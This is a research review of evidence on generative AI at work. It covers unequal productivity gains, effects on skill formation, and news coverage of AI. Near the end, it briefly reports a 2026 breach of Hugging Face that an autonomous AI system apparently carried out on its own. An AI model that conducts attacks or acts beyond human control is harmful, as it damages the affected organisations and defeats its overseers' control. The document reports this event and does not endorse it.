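The chatbot narrowed the gap in quality but not in speed. It saved the less educated group about 1 minute out of 10.7 and the more educated group about 1.5 minutes out of 10.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Similarly, in Noy and Zhang's study, weak and strong writers saved about the same amount of time, but only the weak ones got better grades. A survey that measures only hours saved would miss this narrowing in quality.

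More and less educated people relied on the chatbot about equally, sending it almost three messages each on average. The more educated gave it more detailed instructions and more often paraphrased its answer or combined it with their own writing. The less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in the whole answer. The researchers think these habits help explain why a gap between the groups remained, but they did not assign the habits at random, so the study can't confirm that explanation.

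The trial also made the chatbot unusually easy to use. It sat next to the task, came with a short tutorial and needed no background information. In the less educated group, 81 per cent used it, compared with 86 per cent in the more educated group. The researchers warn that use may be more unequal in real workplaces, which could weaken or even reverse the leveling effect.

### When stronger users gain more

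Some studies have found the opposite of leveling. The Argentine paper cites a field experiment by Otis and colleagues in which AI gave business advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya. On average, the advice had no clear effect on revenue or profit, but it helped entrepreneurs who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. The paper also cites a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

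Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that a different kind of skill mattered. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They randomly assigned some students to study only with the free version of ChatGPT and the rest to study with anything except large language models. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56 per cent and the other group 48 per cent.

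Students with high grades gained no more from ChatGPT than students with low grades, and prior knowledge of the subject made no clear difference by itself. Students gained more when they had what Anand and Idan call "AI Interaction Competence", the ability to write precise prompts, check the answers and refine them. Beginners with this skill gained the most, far more than beginners without it.

The finding about skill is less certain than the average gain. The paper describes the measure in one place as a rating that students gave themselves and in another as something inferred from their behavior, so it is unclear what it captures. The study also had so few students that it could have missed a moderate effect of grades or prior knowledge. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so the two groups who took the exam may have differed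 in more than their study method. The exam also tested what students had learned, not what they could produce with AI.

If prompting skill matters, some of the disadvantage may be easy to fix. Anand and Idan gave some beginners in the ChatGPT group a map of the topics with a suggested study order. These students averaged 45 per cent on the exam, compared with 38 per cent for beginners who had ChatGPT alone, and the map seemed to help the least skilled prompters most. Both results are only weakly significant. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

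Whether AI levels or divides probably depends on what the work requires from the user. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, represent the combined contribution of a person's skill *s* and the AI's assistance *a* by a function *h*(*s*, *a*), which can take different forms. If AI can replace skill, the two simply add up:

*h* = *s* + *a*

Take a novice with a skill of 1 and an expert with a skill of 4, and ignore differences in effort. Two units of AI assistance bring them to 3 and 6, so the expert goes from four times the novice's level to twice. If the work needs skill and AI together, a better form is

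*h* = √(*s* × *a*)

Raising *a* from 1 to 4 now takes the novice from 1 to 2 and the expert from 2 to 4, which doubles both values and the gap between them.

The Argentine task looks more like the first case because the chatbot had all the facts and could write a good answer with little guidance. A business owner has to know what to ask and which advice to ignore, so running a business looks more like the second. Many jobs contain both kinds of work, so an employee might catch up with colleagues on one task and fall behind on another.

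### Who reports saving time

The most detailed survey evidence comes from Northeastern University, which questioned 38,375 American adults between June 21 and August 11, 2026. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers of the 20,275 who had jobs. Of these workers, 45% used AI for work at least once a month, and 33% both did so and said it saved them at least an hour a week. The table shows how the second share differs between groups.

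| Comparison | Group with the higher share | Group with the lower share |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Graduate degree: 59% | High school: 20% |
| Household income | $100,000 or more: 54% | Under $50,000: 19% |
| Industry | Information and technology: 74% | Hospitality or service: 20% |
| Sex | Men: 38% | Women: 27% |
| Age | 25 to 44: 39% | 18 to 24: 25% |

Workers aged 45 to 64 were close to the youngest group, at 28 per cent. Banking and finance (54 per cent) and professional services (50 per cent) came after technology, while health care and social assistance (26 per cent) was near the bottom. A software engineer is also likely to be educated, well paid and male, so the table does not show how much any one of these characteristics matters on its own.

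The hours saved are even more concentrated, with 8 per cent of workers accounting for half of them. When Lazer and colleagues valued each hour by household income, the 10 per cent of workers with the most valuable savings accounted for 68 per cent of the total value. Household income is a crude measure of what an hour of work is worth, because it includes any partner's earnings.

Training was also associated with larger gains. About a third of AI users had received formal training from their employer, and 83 per cent of those trained saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 per cent of other users. The training may have helped, or employers may have trained the people whose jobs suited AI best.

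All of these savings are self-reported and come from a nonprobability sample, meaning one not drawn at random from the population. The researchers recruited people online until they had enough of each age, sex and ethnic group in every state, then weighted the answers to match the population on those characteristics and on education and type of area. Weighting cannot correct the result if people who take online surveys use AI more than others of the same age and schooling.

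Government data suggest that the largest reported time savings are too high. The US Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 15 per cent of workers who had used AI in the previous week said it had saved them more than four hours. In the Northeastern survey, 9 per cent of all workers, or a fifth of AI users, reported saving at least eight hours a week. The questions differed, but the Census Bureau asked only people who had used AI that week, which should have raised the share reporting large savings. The estimate that 8 per cent of workers get half of the hours saved depends heavily on these large claims.

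The ranking of the groups is more reliable than the size of the savings. The Census Bureau also found that workers with a bachelor's degree were more likely to use AI at work.

### Better jobs, more AI

The American Job Quality Study adds a broader measure than education or income. The polling company Gallup runs it with two nonprofit organizations, Jobs for the Future and The Families & Workers Fund. Peck (2026) reports in *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs* that Gallup surveyed 17,874 employed adults between January and March 2026 and found that only 41 per cent had a quality job. To qualify, a job had to meet minimum standards on things such as pay and benefits, safety, respectful treatment and predictable hours.

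AI users were well above that average. Gallup found that 52 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly held quality jobs, compared with 32 per cent of those who never used it. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28 per cent of employees used AI at least weekly and 54 per cent never used it. These figures imply that about 36 per cent of people in quality jobs used AI at least weekly, compared with about 23 per cent of other employees.

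AI users report gains in speed and creativity, but Jones (2026) stresses in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that these users were already more likely to hold quality jobs. The study shows that the benefits, whatever their size, go mostly to people whose working conditions are already good. The reported gains therefore do not establish that AI makes jobs better.

### Gain per user and rate of use

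The average benefit to a group depends on two numbers, which trials and surveys treat differently. If a share *u* of the group uses AI and each user saves *g* hours a week, the average saving across the whole group is

*A* = *u* × *g*

Suppose a company employs 100 receptionists and 100 analysts. AI helps the receptionists more, but few of them use it.

| | Receptionists | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
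| Hours saved by each user | 3 | 2 |
| Share who use AI | 20% | 80% |
| Average hours saved per employee | 0.6 | 1.6 |

A trial in which everybody at a company used AI would show receptionists saving 50 per cent more time than analysts. A survey of the same company would show analysts saving more than two and a half times as much as receptionists on average. Both results would be correct, because the survey averages include employees who don't use AI. If 80 per cent of receptionists used AI and each user saved three hours, the receptionists' average would rise to 2.4 hours, which is higher than the analysts' average.

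The Northeastern figures make it possible to separate the two numbers for real workers, at least roughly. Seventy-four per cent of people with a graduate degree used AI for work at least monthly, compared with 30 per cent of high school graduates. Dividing the share who save time by the share who use AI gives the proportion of users who save at least an hour a week:

- graduate degree: 59 ÷ 74 ≈ 80 per cent
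- high school: 20 ÷ 30 ≈ 67 per cent

Among people who use AI, the difference in time saved between education groups is fairly modest. If high school graduates used AI as often as people with graduate degrees, and two thirds of users still saved at least an hour a week, 49 per cent of high school graduates would save that much instead of 20 per cent. The gap between the groups would shrink from 39 percentage points to 10, so by this calculation unequal use accounts for about three quarters of it.

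That probably overstates what wider use could achieve, because the people who don't use AI often have jobs in which it can do little. A cook who started using a chatbot might save no time. The calculation also counts how many people save an hour or more, not how many hours each saves.

More educated users probably still save more time because tasks that suit AI fill more of their week. A shop assistant who spends one hour a week writing emails can save at most that hour, while an analyst who spends ten hours on reports saves three even if AI cuts the time by only 30 per cent.

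### Why people with the same tools use them differently

Even in organizations that make AI tools available, leaders use AI more often than other employees. Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 67 per cent of leaders in these organizations used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 52 per cent of managers and 46 per cent of employees who don't manage anyone. Gallup attributes the gap to leaders and managers doing more of the desk work that suits current tools.

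Bick and colleagues found large differences in AI use even among people doing very similar work, so job content cannot fully explain who uses it. They concluded that understanding who adopts AI may matter as much as understanding which tasks it helps with. Managers may be part of the reason for these differences. According to Gallup, frequent AI use is almost twice as common among employees whose managers encourage it, although managers may also be more likely to encourage AI use where it is more useful.

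Non-users also see less reason to start. In the Northeastern survey, 51 per cent of AI users said AI was making people in their line of work more productive, but only 10 per cent of other workers agreed. Some non-users are surely right about their own jobs. Others may be like the less educated participants in Argentina, who gained most when given a chatbot. Nobody has yet tested how many belong in each group, which would require giving AI to a random sample of non-users at work.

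### Who keeps the saved time

With AI, a support agent might need only seven hours to help the customers who used to take her eight. If she goes home early, she gets the gain. If her manager gives her more customers for the same pay, her employer gets it. If competing companies make the same saving and cut their prices, customers eventually get most of it.

Trials rarely show who gets the gains, because they tend to let the participant keep them. Merali's participants earned a fixed amount per task, so anyone who finished sooner earned more per minute. Most employees aren't paid this way. The Danish records showed no effect on pay by the end of 2024, so little of the gain had reached workers as money. But the office workers who spent less time on email also worked less outside regular hours, which suggests that employees keep at least part of the time they save.

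Workers may find it harder to keep the time they save as AI use spreads. Lazer and colleagues asked workers whether their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available. Among those at workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66 per cent said yes, compared with 25 per cent where only a few people did. Possibly this is because an employee who is the only one using AI can finish a report early and tell nobody, but once the whole department uses it, the manager knows how long a report takes. The survey cannot confirm this explanation, because demanding employers may also push hardest for AI.

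Many workers expect to get little of the gains. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the polling firm Ipsos and the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, 51 per cent said that the benefits of widespread AI use at work would go only or mostly to business owners and executives. Six per cent said that most or all of them would go to workers. These answers are predictions, and they reflect trust in employers more than where the gains have gone so far.

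The customers' share of the gains is the least studied. Customers gain when service improves and the price stays the same, but surveys of workers' time don't measure this. When researchers measured it at Alibaba, they found that AI made customers slightly more satisfied but no less likely to return with the same problem.

It is also unclear whether leveling performance on a task will make pay more equal. If AI lets a beginner work as well as an experienced colleague, the employer could pay the beginner more, but it could also pay experienced workers less or hire fewer beginners. Young workers seem to fear the worse outcomes. In the Northeastern survey, 27 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 expected AI to have only a negative effect on their job over the next five years, compared with about 15 per cent of those aged 25 to 64 and 9 per cent of people who set strategy for their organization.

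## Effects on users' skills and workload

In many trials, beginners gained the most from AI, and they also have the most left to learn. Nearly all of these gains were measured while people still had access to the tool. If using it slows how fast they build their own skills, a gain measured this year overstates the benefit over a working life.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. AI raises a new analyst's output by 20 per cent. Without it, practice would have made her 3 per cent more productive every year, but AI does much of the work she would have practised on, so she improves by only 1 per cent a year. After *n* years, her output as a multiple of its starting level is 1.2 × 1.01^*n* with AI, compared with 1.03^*n* without it. Her output is still higher with AI after nine years, but lower after ten. After 19 years, she has produced less in total than she would have without AI.

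The example assumes that the tool never improves and that its benefit depends on her skill. If either assumption is wrong, she may never fall behind. Aouad and colleagues also find that users can fall behind, using a general model in which people choose how hard to work and their skill depends on past effort. In the model, more AI assistance raises output at any given level of skill, but it also reduces effort and so lowers the skill that people reach, which can reduce output by more than the assistance raises it.

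*Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings think tank, extends the worry about lost skills to whole professions. It argues that today's gains come mainly from experts who built their judgment before AI existed, and that firms now hire fewer of the juniors who would replace them. The claim about experts seems to conflict with the trials in which beginners gained most. But juniors could gain most today and still learn too little to become experts. Researchers can test this by measuring how well juniors who have used AI work without it.

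### Learning a new programming tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 programmers. All knew Python, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

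In Shen and Tamkin's study, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations. That is about 15 per cent of the available points, though the paper gives 17 per cent. The AI group was not clearly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

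They also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and for explanations | 5 | 68% or 86%, depending on the order | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
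| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who asked the AI for explanations learned far more than people who had it do the work. But the groups were very small and participants weren't assigned to them, so curious programmers may ask more questions and learn more with any tool.

### Solving problems after the AI disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In two of them, participants solved fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions already loaded, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. After 11 or 12 problems the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used shorter sets of reading questions. The table shows the results for the final three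 problems.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The repeat experiment tested participants before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in how often participants skipped problems could be due to chance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes the three experiments as a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations, but that figure matches only the reading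 experiment. The repeat, the largest of the three, found a loss of 0.20.

In the repeat experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used AI mainly to get answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had started out about equally good at fractions, though the people who asked for hints may have cared more about learning.

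It is hard to tell how much of this is a loss of ability or persistence. People without AI had just worked through a dozen problems by hand, so they had more practice. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so people had little reason to keep trying once they lost the AI's help. They also did the final problems immediately afterwards, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts even a day.

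*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, supports the explanation that practice matters most. People who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. After accounting for that effort and for initial ability, the researchers detected no effect from how often people asked the AI for help.

### When people learn from AI

Using AI can also improve people's own skills. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 2,238 people a short lesson on five principles of professional writing. Some then practiced by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, and others practiced alone. The AI group typed about a quarter as much, but the letters they later wrote without AI were 0.38 standard deviations better. The advantage was just as large the next day. In a later experiment, people who only looked at an AI-improved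 letter gained as much as people who used the tool, so people seem to learn from the examples it produces.

The test favored the tool because the tool applied the same five principles that graders used to score the letters. When other readers chose which applicant to interview, they picked letters from the AI group 54 per cent of the time and letters from people who had practiced alone 50 per cent of the time. One of the researchers works for Microsoft, which sells AI writing tools.

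Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the task scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. Cheating on the test may explain up to a third of that gain. A week later, again without AI, the group that had used it was still 5.1 points ahead. Students who had mostly used AI to explain concepts kept much of their advantage. Those who had AI write for them produced better essays on the day, but not a week later.

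Both groups studied for about 33 minutes, but the AI group spent less of that time writing and more reading. An employee who saves time on a report usually moves on to the next task. Contractor and Reyes make the same point about students, and warn that their result does not mean widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

They also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments, mostly in education. Learning improved by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, but many of the gains came from AI that acted as a coach. In one experiment, which Yao also describes, high school students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 17 per cent lower grades on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints caused no such loss.

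The Argentine trial in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* found no harm on average either. After solving the business problem, participants answered questions about it without the chatbot. Less educated people who had used the chatbot scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had been without it. The researchers call this "carry over" rather than learning, because people could repeat what the chatbot had just told them. Even this depended on attention, since among people who relied heavily on the chatbot, those who spent longer on the task did much better on the questions than those who rushed, although both groups' original answers were equally good.

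Autor and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to working life because patent lawyers used AI in their own profession for three months. According to the newsletter The Signal, the trial covered 133 lawyers at 11 US firms, and those who had used AI outperformed the rest by 0.32 standard deviations in a final test taken without it. The gain went to senior lawyers. Juniors showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly, which suggests that AI helped some of them learn while others relied on it instead of learning.

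Support agents who had used AI for months stayed faster during outages, so AI does not inevitably weaken its users' skills. The risk is greatest for beginners who hand the task over to AI and spend the saved time on something else.

### Years of programming practice

A three-month study covers only a small part of a career. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming puzzles and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records do not show who used AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections after a failure.

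Most users had never reached the finals of two major contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Among these users, a trace one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6 per cent of the average gain. Among users who had reached the finals, there was no clear relationship. In the university contest, recent entrants whose practice had shifted further toward the AI pattern were on higher-scoring teams, though this could be due to chance. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, screen out people who let AI do their practice for them.

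This is weak evidence that AI caused the difference. Practice habits did not change abruptly when ChatGPT appeared. New and older users also solved the easiest problems on the first attempt about equally often, though AI should have helped most with those. The contrast between finalists and other users depends partly on which people kept practicing and so stayed in the analysis. If the trace captures AI use, that use was associated with somewhat slower improvement, not a collapse in skill.

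A study of doctors comes closer to showing that people lost a skill they already had. Yao cites figures from clinics that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of cases before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain the drop, and the AI analyzed images rather than producing text.

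### Skills that nobody misses

People have lost skills to tools before and rarely want them back. Lira and colleagues cite studies in which drivers who relied on GPS had poorer spatial memory, but few drivers have returned to paper maps. People who use AI may likewise not miss being able to format a cover letter or remember the exact commands in Trio. Losing a skill does little harm if the tool is always available and nearly always right.

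The comparison with calculators fails for the skill of noticing when the tool is wrong. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, but GPT-4 produced fluent arguments for the wrong brand, and many consultants believed them. Someone has to catch such mistakes, and the programmers who learned with AI did worst at this kind of checking.

Some skills also matter because others depend on them. A calculator can add fractions, but as Liu and colleagues point out, a student who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra. People need other skills for when AI is unavailable, as a doctor does if the clinic has it in only some rooms. The reply is therefore strongest for experienced people giving up routine tasks, and weakest for students and trainees.

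### Where the saved time goes

Some of the time AI saves becomes free time, as it did for the office workers with Copilot. But most Danish chatbot users spent the saved time on other tasks, and many workers in the Northeastern survey said their employer had come to expect more of them.

People may also choose to work harder. Yao cites a 2026 survey of 1,943 US workers by Kim and colleagues, in which people who thought AI complemented their effort said they had worked harder since it arrived, while those who thought it replaced their effort did not. Harder work is not always a burden, because a good tool can make an extra hour more rewarding. The summary does not cover whether these workers welcomed working harder.

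Checking AI output also takes time. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2024 study by Mozannar and colleagues in which programmers using Copilot spent more than half of their coding time checking and editing its suggestions. They may still have finished sooner, since reading code can be quicker than writing it. Problems arise when people skip the checking and send the result to someone else.

### When colleagues do the checking

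AI makes it easy to produce a report that looks finished, and a reader may need a long time to discover that it is not. At the software company that ordered a doubling of its output, reviewers had more code to check, but the additional code was not necessarily poor.

Evidence from outside the office suggests that AI-written material can make a reader's job harder. Yao cites experiments by Cowgill and colleagues on hiring and startup investing, in which evaluators' accuracy fell by 4 to 9 per cent when applicants had access to ChatGPT. Another study looked at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, after it banned AI-generated content. Answers became longer and showed more expertise, but fewer people took part. Neither study measured how long readers spent repairing bad work, which an employer would need to know.

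The cost to a team is easy to calculate once somebody has measured that time. Suppose the analyst saves *S* hours a week by having AI draft her report. Each of *n* colleagues spends *c* more hours on it than on a report she wrote herself, and with probability *p* it contains a serious fault that takes *r* hours to repair. The team's average weekly gain is

*N* = *S* − *n*·*c* − *p*·*r*

The table shows three cases in which she saves two hours.

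| What happens to the report | Colleagues' additional time | Team's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| One colleague checks it for 30 minutes | 0.5 hours | gains 1.5 hours |
| Six colleagues each spend 20 minutes working out what it means | 2 hours | breaks even |
| One colleague checks it for 30 minutes and, one week in four, spends 8 hours repairing it | 2.5 hours on average | loses 0.5 hours |

If the colleague is a manager whose time costs twice as much as the analyst's, the team loses money once checking takes more than one hour, instead of two. In each of these cases, the analyst would report in a survey that AI saves her two hours a week.

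## What news coverage says about AI and what the public believes

For most people who use AI at work, the measured gain is at most a few hours a week, before subtracting the time spent checking its output. The advocates also claim that public debate gives even these modest gains too little weight. News archives can show how much attention the benefits get, and opinion polls can show what people believe, although pollsters usually ask about AI's effect on society rather than the time it saves.

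### How researchers count the news

In a content analysis, researchers sort many articles by the same written rules. They choose the outlets and dates, search an archive for terms such as "artificial intelligence", and drop articles that mention the subject only in passing. They then write a codebook that defines each label, and people or AI models apply the labels to every remaining article.

Coders of news articles often disagree, especially about tone. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), all journalists, describe testing a codebook on ten articles. With five options, from strongly positive to strongly negative, all three chose the same tone for only 25 per cent of the articles. They could not agree on where "weakly" ended and "strongly" began. Agreement improved when they cut the options to three, but the codebook then no longer separated mild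 approval from wild enthusiasm.

A high rate of agreement can also mislead. If 90 per cent of headlines are neutral, two coders who hand out labels at random in those proportions will still agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers therefore often report a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is how often the coders disagreed and *D*ₑ is how often they would have disagreed by chance. The random coders disagree on 18 per cent of headlines, exactly the rate expected by chance, so their alpha is 0. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and researchers usually hope for at least 0.8.

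### Tone, benefits and volume

A count of positive articles does not measure how much attention the benefits get. Suppose a newspaper publishes ten articles about AI in June, six of them positive, and 50 in September, 20 of them positive. The number of positive articles has more than tripled, but their share has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent. Advocates and critics of AI could each cite whichever figure suits their case.

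An article's tone is also separate from what it reports about AI's effects on users. Coverage of a chipmaker's soaring share price is positive but doesn't describe what AI does for the people who use it. A negative article about a lawyer who cited cases a chatbot had invented may still mention that the chatbot usually saves lawyers time.

Some negative articles are based on the assumption that AI is useful. The Danish coders labelled the headline "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry" as negative. Of the 27 articles they found about companies that made little or no use of AI, 78 per cent were negative, and these made up about a fifth of all the negative articles in the study. Some of these companies had rejected AI on principle, but others were in the news for falling behind, a criticism that an advocate of AI would welcome.

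### Mostly favorable coverage up to 2025

Before ChatGPT, critics usually said that AI reporting was too friendly to the industry. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen's essay for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, describes the institute's 2018 study of British news coverage of AI. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies of AI coverage, most of which found that the coverage was largely positive about AI and focused on economics.

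American newspapers were more divided. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzed 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. Benefits were more prominent in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. Most articles contained both. At least 67 per cent mentioned a benefit and at least 64 per cent mentioned a cost, based on adding up the study's categories.

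The emphasis on benefits varied widely with the newspaper and the sources quoted. Benefits were more prominent in 58 per cent of The Wall Street Journal's articles and 29 per cent of The Washington Post's. When reporters quoted only people with a stake in the AI product, 71 per cent of the articles emphasized benefits, compared with 12 per cent when they quoted nobody with a stake. Part of this gap probably reflects the subject, since a product launch and an investigation into police surveillance call for different sources.

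The most common complaint, in 53 per cent of the articles, was that AI did not work very well. Five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity, though these concerns dominate debate now.

ChatGPT greatly increased coverage of AI but did not immediately make it hostile. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* found three and a half times as many positive headlines as negative ones from August 2024 to July 2025, although most were neutral. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* summarizes a study of full articles from 500 major outlets during 2025. It was published by CARMA, a media analysis firm that works for companies' communications departments. The table shows these results alongside those of the two smaller studies.

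| Material | Period | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 articles in three US newspapers | July 2021 to June 2022 | 46% | 37% |
| 20,581 headlines | August 2024 to July 2025 | 18.3% | 5.1% |
| 12,000 articles in 37 markets | 2025 | 57% | 13% |
| 498 articles on AI in Danish companies | 2025 | 47% | 21% |

Each study defined "positive" differently, so the rows do not show a trend. The American study compared the prominence of benefits and costs, while the Danish one used only the headline and the line beneath it. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* also found that investment and market growth were major themes, so many of its positive headlines may have been about share prices. The Danish sample leans positive because it included only articles that linked AI to a Danish company. Much of it came from trade publications, whose coverage was 54 per cent positive and 11 per cent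 negative. Coverage in national news media was almost evenly split, with 38 per cent positive and 34 per cent negative.

Still, positive articles outnumbered negative ones in all four studies, and productivity was well represented. In CARMA's analysis, automation and efficiency made up 25 per cent of the coverage of AI's uses, the largest share. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that business adoption received nearly ten times as much attention as workforce disruption.

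These figures weaken Schmidt's complaint that the industry leaves out the positives. Chief executives made up 43 per cent of the leading commentators in CARMA's 2025 sample and were consistently the most positive group. Amodei, whose warnings annoy some of his competitors, received 4 per cent of the coverage of AI leaders that year, compared with 33 per cent for Altman.

A narrower complaint may be right, that the press says too little about how AI helps individuals. Much of the favorable coverage was about companies, and a reader who learns that AI cut a bank's costs learns little about whether it would help with her own reports. In September 2025, the Danish business newspaper Børsen published the kind of story the advocates want, under the headline "ChatGPT saves him ten hours of work a week". It is unclear how rare such stories are, because the published counts don't separate them from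 the rest.

### Bad news about AI and bad news in general

American coverage seems gloomier than this. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. Two AI models identified the lesson of each article, such as "innovation needs oversight", and rated its tone. North American articles about AI stressed risk, greed and bias more often than articles elsewhere, and covered progress and cooperation less.

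But the same outlets were even more negative about other subjects. By the study's estimate, 33 per cent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41 per cent of articles on other subjects, so the negative coverage of AI there at least partly reflects how negative the news is in general. In the other three regions, no more than 15 per cent of AI articles were negative.

Piper and Pearman took the comparison articles from those that turned up in the search for "AI" but were mainly about something else, so they are not a random sample of all news. This keeps the two groups similar in some ways, but it leaves out most crime and sport stories.

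Piper and Pearman also tried to separate caution about AI from general gloom. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson, and the gap shrank to 5 points after they accounted for tone. That adjustment may remove too much, because a warning about AI usually makes a story's tone negative, so accounting for tone also removes some of the caution they wanted to measure. The comparison with other news avoids this problem and is more convincing.

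### Which dangers the news reports

Stories about rogue AI were a small part of the coverage until at least late 2024, although some advocates believe they crowd out everything else. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Using an AI model, they identified 16,312 articles, or 38 per cent, that described at least one harm or risk. The table shows how many of these articles covered each kind of risk. An article could cover several.

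| Type of risk | Share of articles that reported a harm or risk |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs, deception and elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including overreliance and loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 per cent of the whole collection. Economic risks such as job losses appeared in three and a half times as many.

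These shares are approximate. The AI model that sorted the risks often disagreed with the researchers' own labels, and the researchers dropped six categories that it handled poorly. They also could not collect articles behind paywalls, so the sample leaves out much of the best-resourced reporting.

News coverage of AI risk varies with the politics of the outlet. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study of articles from the same period, found that US outlets on the left and right both covered failures of AI safety. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about AI that could wipe out humanity. Two Americans who complain about too much AI doom in the news could therefore be thinking of different kinds of articles.

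### The change in 2026

Coverage has become less favorable since then. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analyzed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 for CARMA. The positive share fell from 57 per cent in 2025 to 47 per cent, and the negative share rose from 13 to 28 per cent. Cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, job losses and military uses of AI drove the increase in negative coverage. The most common narrative was still AI as a "productivity miracle".

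The fall was larger over the next three months. Doglu (2026), in *AI Reputation in Media*, reports CARMA's finding that only 32 per cent of 3,481 articles published between July and September 2026 were positive. In September, fear and concern made up 38 per cent of the emotional signals CARMA identified, exceeding excitement (32 per cent) for the first time.

One cause was a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed in July that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models were responsible. Reporters covered the breach first as a cybersecurity story and then as evidence that AI could operate beyond human control.

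As positive coverage fell, the share of balanced articles rose from 12 per cent in the first half of the year to 32 per cent in the third quarter. There was no matching rise in hostile coverage, and the share of articles that were neither positive nor balanced fell slightly, from 41 to 36 per cent. Many journalists seem to have kept writing about the benefits while adding the risks to the same article.

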